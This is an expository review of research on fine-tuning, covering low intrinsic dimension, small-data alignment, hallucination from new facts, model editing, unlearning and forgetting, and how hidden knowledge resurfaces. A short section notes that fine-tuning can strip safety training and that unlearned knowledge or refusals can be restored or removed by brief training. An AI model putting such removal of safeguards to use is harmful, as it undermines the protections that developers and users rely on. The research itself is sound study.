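LoRA grew out of earlier experiments on how few adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wrote the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that turns those d numbers into a change to all the weights. Training adjusts only z. The setup resembles a control panel with d sliders, where each slider moves every weight in the network by its own randomly chosen amount. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, for example, the sliders have to reach 76.5%.

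RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, needed only 207 trainable numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same, and 774 for pairs of questions. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa model from scratch and measured this count, the intrinsic dimension, for six tasks every 10,000 steps. The count kept falling during pretraining, even though the pretraining used no data from those tasks. Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers.

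These results suggest that fine-tuning needs so few numbers because the network has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. But the 90% threshold makes the figures look more impressive than they are. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time if the answers were evenly split. The last tenth of the score may also take far more numbers to reach than the rest.

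### A thousand examples

Fine-tuning can also work with few examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and carefully chosen answers, about 750,000 tokens. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated its answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had also learned from human feedback. The model usually did better than a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. Adding only 30 sample dialogues to the fine-tuning data greatly improved its ability to hold a conversation.

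To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their experiment is good evidence that a little data can turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant, but weaker evidence that the model learns only style from that data. Raters may prefer an answer for its style, and the comparison didn't separately measure what the model knew.

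Later work limits the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained model either on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on 1,000 examples of one task. The task examples worked much better for school mathematics and for questions that take several steps of reasoning. So the content of the examples matters, although 1,000 is still a small number. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed much longer programs for models fresh from pretraining, which also suggests that later training can add more than style.

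### Teaching unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on many facts that it had never seen, which none of the experiments above did. To find out which facts the model already knew, they first collected 170 answers to each question, such as "Where is Benedict located?", using ten different sets of four worked examples as prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They sorted the known facts by how consistently the model answered correctly when it always chose its most likely next token.

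They then fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 questions and varied the share that covered facts it didn't know. The test questions were about other facts, so a lower score meant training had made the model worse at using what it already knew.

The model took much longer to learn the unknown facts. Its test score usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known training examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it gave the right answer to every training question, but by then its test score had often fallen. The table shows the results for training on facts of only one kind.

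| Training facts | All test facts, at the peak | All test facts, after 50 passes | Best-known test facts, at the peak | Best-known test facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

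Across their mixtures of known and unknown facts, test accuracy followed a simple formula:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the same for unknown facts. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives 40.6% once the model has fitted only the known half, and 36.4% once it has fitted both. The harm also extended to kinds of questions that were absent from the training data. For example, training on where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded an organisation.

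Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. In one test, they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", and the model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% between the peak and 50 passes. Without the replacement, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. This supports their interpretation, since it suggests that the damage comes from learning the unfamiliar answers rather than from training for longer.

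Other researchers found a related side effect, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) notes a widespread view that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and that fine-tuning mainly helps the model use it. Still, Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and used short factual questions rather than longer texts.

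Learning the new facts took little computation. Fifty passes through 6,000 short questions is 300,000 training examples, a tiny amount next to the trillions of tokens used in modern pretraining. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones, but it already had the information it needed for the known ones. The side effects of adding facts are a bigger drawback than the computation.

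Small corrections also seem to have trouble with large amounts of new material. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained models on up to 20 billion tokens of code and mathematics. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA fitted the new material in those experiments less well than full fine-tuning. It also did less damage to earlier abilities when the material was code. After 20 billion tokens, LoRA models with a rank of 256 scored 0.617 on tests of those abilities, compared with 0.545 for fully fine-tuned models. In mathematics, the two methods did nearly equal damage. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) confirms that LoRA can still cause substantial forgetting.

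### A wrapper over an intact ability

When fine-tuning changes what a model does, it may remove the old ability or leave it in place under a small modification. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using language models small enough to examine closely. They trained a model on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting the a's, then fine-tuned it to count the b's. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

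When pretraining had included little practice with b's, the model took this shortcut. It did well on strings with one more b than a and badly on others, and its accuracy at counting a's collapsed. Three kinds of evidence showed that it could still count a's:

- Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the counting of a's. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought the old ability back and made the model worse at the new task.
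- They trained a probe, a simple formula that reads information from a network's internal activity. It could still recover the number of a's.
- They fine-tuned the model again, this time to count a's. In the hardest case it reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned only to count b's in pretraining needed 4,500 steps, and got there only with a larger step size.

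The deletion result is the most convincing of these because the model itself started counting a's again, whereas a probe can find information that a model no longer uses. Jain and colleagues call the small modification a "wrapper".

These experiments show that fine-tuning can leave an old ability almost untouched, but the result depends on the conditions. Jain and colleagues deliberately built the shortcut into the data and, as developers often do, used step sizes 10 or 100 times smaller than in pretraining. When they used the larger of the two step sizes and data without the shortcut, fine-tuning changed the model's internal computation more deeply.

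They also tested models that write short children's stories. These models had learned to write plot twists in pretraining, and fine-tuning then taught them to avoid twists. After fine-tuning, one version wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a comparison model that had never seen stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 56% for the first model and 31% for the comparison model. After 3,000 steps, the shares were 75% and 81%, so the head start from the old knowledge had disappeared. The measurements were noisy, though, and another version's share fell from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300.

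Evidence from larger models is less direct. Hu and colleagues' analysis of GPT-3 fits the idea that fine-tuning often adjusts existing abilities. So do experiments by Deeb and Roger and by Doshi and Stickland, in which brief training restored knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove from language models. These results support the broad idea that old abilities can survive a change in behaviour, but they do not show that a few neurons control the change in a large model, as was the case in the small ones.

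### Editing single facts

Model editing changes one fact by altering a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a chosen question while its other answers stay the same. Some methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, first locate weights that store the fact and then rewrite them.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, compared editing with unlearning on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. They describe both as the same problem, which is to find new weights θ′ that minimise

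L_change(θ′) + λ₁L_keep(θ′) + λ₂R(θ′, θ)

L_change measures how far the model is from the desired answers, L_keep measures how much its other answers have changed, and R measures how far the weights have moved. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these three terms. The desired answer is a new fact in editing and a neutral answer that favours no fact in unlearning.

They arranged facts from economics, physics, history and biology in a hierarchy, from broad concepts through subtopics to specific items. They then tried to change facts at each level using between 1 and 10,000 training examples. Specific facts were the easiest to change, and the methods could reach near-perfect accuracy on them with few examples. The maximum accuracy was lower for broad concepts, because changing one should also change many facts that depend on it. For example, if a model learns that Lyon is the capital of France,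 it should stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital.

Editing often failed to produce this kind of consistency. As the amount of training data grew, models could accept a new fact when asked directly but contradict it when asked the same thing in reverse. History was the hardest subject to change. In open-ended answers, the two methods also tended to fail in different ways:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
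|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge remains | 20% | 35% |
| Related facts change by mistake | 35% | 15% |
| New answers contradict related knowledge | 30% | 12% |
| Unrelated performance gets worse | 18% | 10% |

According to the paper's summary of findings, editing causes the most unwanted changes at higher levels of the hierarchy, but according to its detailed results, this happens at lower levels.

With 1,000 examples, unlearning took about 0.2 hours on one processor and editing took about 6 hours. In these experiments unlearning, like editing, taught the model a new answer instead of a neutral one. The experiments therefore compared two ways of replacing a fact, rather than removal with addition, so the 30-fold difference in speed isn't clear evidence against the claim about computing time. Unlearning also left more of the old knowledge behind than editing did.

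Accuracy in the subject that Luo and colleagues tried to change was also modest. The questions had four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. Unlearning reached at most 30%, while editing reached 50 to 60% in economics. In a separate test on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, after ten examples, editing reached 25%, no better than guessing, and LoRA and unlearning each reached 16.7%.

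### Undoing a cheap addition

A developer who has kept the LoRA correction, BA, can easily undo the addition. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA from the adapted weights gives back the original weights, W₀. For this kind of addition, removing the skill takes less computation than the training run that added it, contrary to the claim that removal takes more.

Someone who has only the adapted weights can't do that subtraction, but may still be able to restore the old behaviour. Jain and colleagues did so either by deleting a few neurons or by training briefly on the old task. They warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for something unrelated. Some late additions are harder to remove, however. When Yu and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn refusals of unsafe requests, the refusals usually disappeared most slowly if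 the model had learned them last.

The experiments therefore support the claim that redirecting abilities a model already has takes little training, and reversing the change may take just as little. Teaching unfamiliar facts takes more training and can make the model worse at using what it knew before. Removing pretrained knowledge may still be harder than either, but the experiments don't support a general rule that adding is easy and removing is hard.

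## Experiments on what survives when a network learns something new

A network can fail a test of old material while the information is still in its weights. This can explain why knowledge that researchers try to remove comes back, even though networks forget too easily when researchers want them to retain what they learned. Experiments in which a network learns one thing after another show how much information can remain after the network stops giving the right answers.

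### Early evidence of catastrophic forgetting

McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews one of their experiments. They trained a network on the 17 addition problems that pair 1 with a digit from 1 to 9, in either order, until it had learned them thoroughly. When they then trained it on problems containing a 2, it abruptly forgot the first set. People forgot much more gradually in a comparable experiment, in which they learned to pair nonsense syllables with one set of adjectives and then with another.

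According to Wikipedia's *Catastrophic interference*, the interference was catastrophic when the network learned the two sets one after the other, but not when it learned them together. This suggests that the network could store both sets and that learning them in sequence caused the forgetting.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, also found that networks that had to tell studied items from new ones rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned others. More learning did not reliably make them better at telling old items from new.

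As French notes, both studies measured exact recognition. This kind of measure can make a partial loss look total. For example, if an answer counts as correct only when it is above 0.9, a network whose answer falls from 1 to 0.64 fails the test just as one whose answer falls to 0 does.

### A network with two weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show partial survival. It multiplies each of two input numbers by the matching weight and adds the results. With weights (1, 0), it answers 1 to the input (1, 0), and this is its old knowledge. It now has to learn to answer 0 to a new input, (0.6, 0.8):

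1. The current answer to the new input is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, which is too high by 0.6.
2. Gradient descent on this example can change the weights only in proportion to the new input. It therefore subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), which leaves weights of (0.64, −0.48).
3. The answer to the new input is now 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0, as required.
4. The answer to the old input is 0.64.

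The network does the new task perfectly, and 64% of the old answer survives without further practice. For inputs of length 1, the surviving share is 1 − c², where c is the overlap between the two inputs, calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products. Here c is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the surviving share is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Learning the new task would overwrite all of the old answer if the inputs were identical (c = 1) and none of it if they were perpendicular (c = 0).

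The network could have learned the new input without losing anything, because weights of (1, −0.75) give the right answer to both inputs. Training on both together would find those weights, but training on the new input alone stops at the nearest weights that solve the new task.

Because of overlap, new learning can spoil old answers without removing them. Overlap also means that a developer who deletes one old answer can damage others worth keeping. For example, training the network to output 0 for (1, 0) moves the original weights to (0, 0), which also changes the output for (0.6, 0.8) from 0.6 to 0.

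We can calculate savings for this network too. Suppose that each training step removes a tenth of the remaining error and that an error below 0.05 counts as success. Learning the old answer from weights of zero takes 29 steps, and relearning it from 0.64 takes 19, so savings are about 34%. That is well below the 64% that survived, because the last part of the error takes just as many steps to remove the second time.

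### Old associations that come back

Networks of the 1980s usually had one weight on each connection, but Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection a slow weight that lasts and a fast one that fades. cybertronai's later reimplementation, *Fast weights with rehearsal*, describes the procedure. The network learns one set of associations and then another, which appears to overwrite the first. Briefly rehearsing a small part of the first set then restores that set.

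*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) proves that this kind of recovery follows from storing many associations in the same weights, even without fast weights, and that it becomes more likely as the number of weights grows. Similarly, relearning some words of a forgotten language seems to bring back others.

The two-weight network shows how this can happen. With weights (1, 0), it holds two facts: the answer to input (1, 0) is 1, and the answer to input (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6. Suppose some disturbance moves the weights to (0.5, −0.5), which changes the answers to 0.5 and −0.1. Relearning only the second fact moves the weights to (0.92, 0.06), and the answer to the first rises from 0.5 to 0.92. The first answer improves because the original weights are among the solutions for the relearned fact, so moving straight to the nearest solution also brings the network closer to its original weights.

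Recovery is likely but not certain for any one fact. If the disturbance had moved the weights to (0.5, 0.5), relearning the second fact would have brought them to (0.44, 0.42). These weights are slightly closer to the original ones, but the answer to the first fact would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.44.

In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1996) showed that training a network on a new, unrelated set of associations can usually improve its imperfect recall of an old set. They attribute this to the large number of directions in which the weights can move, so they expect it in many types of network. Their result is a precedent for Doshi and Stickland's finding that training on unrelated data restored performance in unlearned language models. However, it applies only to imperfect recall, so the network must still have some of the old knowledge.

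### Repeated practice makes forgetting slower

Experiments with only two tasks may exaggerate how badly networks forget. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) taught an ordinary image network ten yes-or-no tasks, one at a time, such as deciding whether a picture contains a red object. At each stage, they drew half of the training examples from the newest task and half from the earlier ones, and trained the network until it was 95% accurate on every task so far.

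Learning the second task badly disrupted the first, as in the classic experiments, but later tasks caused less disruption. By the last few stages, a new task hardly affected the first one. Relearning a task took less training than learning it initially, except for the first task at the second stage, and the training needed fell further each time.

These networks were still practising the old tasks, so Davidson and Mozer also measured what happened without practice. At each stage they copied the network and trained the copy only on the newest task. They described its accuracy on an old task with the formula

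accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5αe^(−βt)

where t is the number of training batches, α is the initial strength of the memory and β is the rate of forgetting. The first 0.5 is there because guessing gets half of the answers right. With β = 0.1, half of the memory's strength is gone after 7 batches, and with β = 0.01 this takes 69. The more often the network had practised a task, the lower its β was.

Repetition could therefore make pretrained knowledge durable regardless of its age. In these experiments, the first task was also the most practised. Among equally practised tasks, later ones generally took less effort to relearn, the opposite of what we would expect if older knowledge were more durable. Davidson and Mozer attribute the easier relearning to the network's growing experience with images in general.

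*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes how Hetherington reduced interference in a network much smaller than a pretrained language model by first training it on a large body of items like those it would learn later. A pretrained language model has had a great deal of such preparation, so results from networks that start with random weights may overstate how much such a model forgets.

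### Where in the network forgetting happens

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the layers responsible for forgetting. They split ten categories of small photographs into two sets of five and trained networks on one set and then the other. After training on the second set, the lower layers, closest to the input, represented images much as before, but the higher layers, closest to the output, had changed considerably.

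Two interventions supported this account. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly reduced how well the network learned it. When Ramasesh and colleagues reset the highest layers to their weights from the end of the first task, accuracy on that task rose significantly, and by more than when they reset the same number of low layers.

The network had thus kept much of the processing that the first task needed. But resetting the high layers restores old information, so the experiment shows where the damage was without showing whether the final weights alone were enough to repair it.

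Ramasesh and colleagues also developed a theory that extends the two-weight example. It treats the lower layers as fixed and lets only the last layer learn. One step of training on the new task then changes the output f for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′)

where the sum runs over the new examples x′, and Θ(x, x′) is the overlap between the network's representations of x and x′. The last factor is how steeply the loss rises with the output for x′. If the overlap is zero for every new example, the old outputs don't change. Overlap alone does not cause forgetting, however. If the new task is identical to the old one, the overlap is as large as it can be, but the required answers are the same and nothing needs to change. Forgetting is therefore worst when tasks are moderately similar.

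How much a network forgets depends on how similarly it represents the old and new inputs, which in turn depends on its training. Ramasesh and colleagues added an "other" category of varied images to a two-category task. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently from the two main categories, which could reduce forgetting when it learned a new task.

### Forgetting that undoes itself

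Language models can also stop answering correctly without losing the underlying knowledge. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) starts from two earlier findings. Kotha and colleagues (2024) restored lost capabilities by changing the prompt. Zheng and colleagues (2025) reversed what they called spurious forgetting by training briefly on a few old examples. They attributed it to a loss of "task alignment", roughly the connection between what a model knows and the task it has to perform.

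Palit and colleagues found a case in which the old facts return while training continues on new facts alone. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, then gave 2,000 people (group A) answers from one half and another 2,000 (group B) answers from the other. They pretrained the network until it recalled both groups perfectly.

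Next they fine-tuned the network on 500 new people, without showing it groups A or B again. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the two old groups declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers came only from group B's half, recall of group B stayed mostly intact at first, but recall of group A went through three phases:

- Collapse: recall fell to 12%, well before the network had learned the new facts.
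- Recovery: recall partly returned as the network learned them.
- Erosion: recall then declined again, slowly and without another recovery.

A second version of the network, with the additional layers transformers normally have, showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Its recall of group A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

The facts of group A had clearly not disappeared during the collapse. At the lowest point, the first network gave the right answer for only 12% of them. But when only the answers in group A's half were ranked, the right one came first for 86% of the facts. Each half held roughly 60 to 110 possible answers per attribute, so a random ranking would have put the right answer first less than 2% of the time.

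### How a common shift hides facts

To explain these phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory. It links keys (what the question is about) to values (the answers). Each key is a list of numbers with the form

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is a part that all keys share, e is a random part that belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Real questions share a part in this way. "The hometown of [name] is [city]" has the same wording for everyone, and only the name and the city differ.

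The model has two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂. W₁ turns the key into a hidden state, an internal list of numbers. A normalization step rescales the hidden state to a fixed magnitude, as in transformers. W₂ turns the result into a score for each possible answer, and the model picks the answer with the highest score.

At the start of fine-tuning, the model spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers, but all the correct answers lie in one half. Almost every new fact therefore calls for the same correction, which is to raise the scores of that half. Because all keys share μ, the correction also reaches the hidden states of old facts:

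rate of change of an old hidden state ≈ −α × average error of the new facts

Here, a fact's error is the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. All the old hidden states move in the same direction, and Palit and colleagues call this movement the common shift.

For example, suppose that for an old fact Boston scores 5, Chicago 3 and Lyon 2, and Lyon is in the half with the new answers. If the common shift adds 4 to every score in that half, Lyon wins with 6. Boston still beats Chicago by 2, so the information that distinguishes them is intact. In simulations of the simple model, recall of group A fell to 17%, but the right answer still scored highest within its own half for 93% of the facts.

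The shift comes first because the model learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each fact. With n new facts, an individual fact's error affects its own hidden state with a weight of 1/n, while the average error affects every hidden state with a weight of α. The simulations used 128 new facts and an α of 0.5, so the average error had 64 times the weight of an individual fact's error.

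### Why the facts come back and later fade

Normalization first strengthens the collapse and then reverses it. Suppose a hidden state has a part of size 3 that identifies the fact and no shared part. Rescaling the state to length 1 makes the identifying part 1. If the common shift first adds a shared part of size 4 at a right angle, the state has length 5, and rescaling shrinks the identifying part to 0.6. The shift therefore makes the hidden states of different facts harder to tell apart.

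The shift initially helps the model with the new facts by drowning out their own parts, which point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers, so drowning them out raises the loss. Gradient descent then reduces the shift. Because the old facts share this shift, they become readable again too.

If s is the size of the common shift, it changes at the rate

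ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγₛ − sγᵢ) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of values in the hidden state and σ is the size of the part specific to each new fact. γₛ measures how strongly the shared direction favours the right answers over the model's current predictions, and γᵢ measures the same for the facts' own parts. Early on, γᵢ is negative, so the shift grows. Later γₛ is close to zero and γᵢ is positive, so the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the formula reduces to αγₛ. Nothing then pulls the shift back, and in the simulations the old facts never returned.

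Recovery is incomplete because the force reducing the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts vanish. Part of the bias towards the new answers also stays in W₂, where normalization can't reverse it. Freezing W₂ during fine-tuning raised recovered recall from 56% to 61%.

Erosion has a separate cause. Each old key also overlaps slightly with the individual parts of the new keys, so each old hidden state drifts in its own direction, and nothing corrects this drift. When the simple model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a random new fact.

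The difference between shift and drift matters for preventing forgetting. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared part of the update to W₁ at every training step, the simple model never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block. Practising 16 of the 128 old facts had a similarly short-lived benefit for the others, raising their lowest recall from 17% to 50% but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

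### Tests in trained transformers

To test whether real transformers forget for the same reason as the simple model, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the small transformer's scores for old facts about the same attribute and subtracted it. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow erosion. Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse and recovery. In the version with the usual additional layers, subtracting the average change raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

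The timing also fitted. Changing the step size and the number of examples per batch moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the network had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. That range depended on the number of new people. With 125 instead of 500, the lowest point came when the network had learned 89% of the new facts.

They then tracked 422 real facts in the version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights, which knew most of them. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned attributes or on real products whose manufacturers it didn't know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

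To test for a common shift, the researchers removed the strongest rank-one part of the total change in each weight matrix. This part, which has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA correction, made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts. The results for invented people are from the smaller of two training sets, which covered 250 people.

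| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random part of the same size did not affect recall of the old facts, so the particular direction matters. Since the edit also lowers recall of the new facts, it might just return the model to an earlier point in fine-tuning. To check this for the real products, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that recalled equally many new facts. When both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

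Forgetting reversed without intervention only with the invented people, and even then only 38% of the old facts were available at step 400. With the real products, recall of the old facts kept falling. Palit and colleagues suggest this is because a product gives clues to its manufacturer, as a car model does to its carmaker. The shared direction then stays useful for the new facts, so training doesn't reverse the shift. Most real training material contains such patterns, so old facts may often stay hidden unless someone intervenes.

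These results are strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can hide facts, because the edit restored them without retraining on them. However, the edit needs the original weights, so it can be used to diagnose forgetting but not to recover knowledge when those weights are unavailable.

### Savings for a single fact

A model may relearn a fact quickly only because it has seen the name or the possible answers before. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, designed an experiment to separate these effects from memory of the fact itself. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, and invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Each fact had one of three histories:

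- Learned: the model trained on the correct fact.
- Control: it saw Myrorak and zoridium equally often but never together.
- Wrong: it learned a false answer to the same question, such as queltrium.

Across the runs, every fact appeared in each history, so differences between facts could not explain the results. All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without any practice on the old ones. When the models had partly forgotten the old facts, Zhou retrained them on each old fact separately.

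The learned facts returned faster than the control facts. Zhou measured this with the log-odds of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the total probability of all the wrong answers. Over the first 16 retraining steps, the log-odds rose by 0.177 more for learned facts than for control facts, which multiplies the odds by about 1.19. In the follow-up with all three histories, learning a wrong answer gave no advantage over the control (a difference of −0.002), so practice at answering the same question probably doesn't explain the faster return. The comparison is imperfect because the wrong answer may itself have slowed relearning.

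The model needed about 0.69 fewer steps to relearn facts than to learn comparable facts it had never seen, which took roughly 3.7 to 4 steps. Prior learning therefore saved about 18% of the steps. The saving is small, and the estimate depends on using a separate set of facts as a baseline, but this method addresses Deeb and Roger's objection about missing baselines better than a simple before-and-after comparison would.

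The forgetting was also incomplete. When retraining began, the learned facts still had an advantage of about 0.4 in log-odds, more than twice the measured savings. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this advantage in two ways, though both adjustments may rely on extrapolation. Using wrong answers and larger steps to force deeper forgetting nearly eliminated the advantage, but it also ruined the model, so savings measured at that point would have been meaningless.

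The facts' scores also rebounded without practice. The learned facts' advantage over the control facts fell to about 0.4 near step 100 of the stream of new facts, then recovered to between 1.1 and 1.5 at step 250. This resembles the collapse and recovery that Palit and colleagues found, although Zhou did not test whether a common shift caused it.

### The limits of invented facts and small networks

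Invented facts let researchers control exactly what a network learns, but they are unusually isolated. Nothing else a model has learned depends on Myrorak's element. A real fact may support many others and appear in thousands of contexts, which could make it harder to erase or give it more ways to return. These experiments also provide little evidence about capabilities such as mathematical reasoning, which can't be measured by checking the rank of a single right answer.

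Another limit is that the language models in these savings and recovery experiments were small. The largest had 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and Zhou notes that earlier studies conflict on how forgetting changes with size. Palit and colleagues expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data than in their simple model, which was deliberately extreme, but they think the collapse itself may be more general.

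Learning new facts also differs from deliberate removal in what it changes. In the simple model of Palit and colleagues, the weights in W₂ that produce group A's answers changed by only about 5% during the collapse, while the weights in the half of W₂ for the new answers changed by more than 60% over fine-tuning. The old answers survived partly because training on the new facts soon stopped affecting the weights that produce them. An unlearning method that trains directly on the forget set can keep working against the answers it is meant to remove, so it may do more lasting damage to them than ordinary fine-tuning does.

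## Experiments on whether early learning lasts longer than late learning

Knowledge from pretraining is usually learned early, repeated often, and used in many other tasks, and any of these could make it hard to remove. The fact that Paris is the capital of France has all three properties. A stranger's phone number that appears once near the start of pretraining is learned just as early, but it isn't repeated or useful for other tasks. To test whether early learning itself lasts longer, an experiment has to vary only when the network learns something. Most of the well-known experiments on early learning change at least two of the three properties.

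### Critical periods

In some animals, poor vision early in life permanently damages sight, even if the eye later recovers, while poor vision in adulthood does much less harm. Biologists call the sensitive window a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for one in networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. For the first epochs (passes through the training data), they blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained every network on sharp images for another 160 epochs.

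A network first trained on blurred images recovered if the blur ended early enough. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rate was up to three times that of a network that had seen only sharp images.

This design changes both how long the blur lasts and when it ends. To test timing separately, a second version kept the blur at 40 epochs and varied only when it started. The network was most sensitive at around epoch 30, while blur late in training did little or no harm.

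Not everything the network learned early had a lasting effect. When Achille and colleagues began training with upside-down images or shuffled category labels, the network recovered soon after they corrected the data. Starting with random noise instead of images did lasting harm, but less than starting with blurred images. Their explanation is that the network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blur that images have no fine detail.

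The researchers studied the effect using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. If one weight changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by an amount roughly proportional to Fδ², where F is that weight's Fisher information. The same change therefore affects the output 100 times as much for a weight with F = 100 as for one with F = 1. Total Fisher information across all the weights rose steeply early in training and then fell, and sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it.

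The most important connections were normally in the middle layers, but after training on blurred images they were in the top layer. The middle layers regained their importance if the blur ended early, but the balance between layers hardly changed if it ended late. Results were similar with a constant step size, so the shrinking steps of a normal training run can't fully explain them.

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) ran a related experiment on networks with two image inputs, blurring only one at first. The networks still neglected that input after 180 further epochs with both inputs sharp. Their accuracy fell less sharply because they could rely on the other input.

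In these experiments, the networks kept a way of processing images that made little use of fine detail. That is quite different from keeping a stored fact, and the results with upside-down images show that a network can easily replace some of what it learns first.

### Starting from an earlier model

Early training can have a lasting effect even when the early and late data are of the same kind. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a set of images and then on the whole set. They compared these "warm-started" networks with networks trained on the whole set from random weights. The table shows accuracy on new images for networks trained with Adam, a common version of gradient descent.

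| Model and images | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, photographs in 10 categories | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Deep network, photographs in 100 categories | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| Deep network, house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, photographs in 10 categories | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Logistic regression lost little because its loss is convex, so the starting weights hardly matter. In a deep network, the first stage seems to lead training to a worse minimum. Even a few epochs on the first half did some damage.

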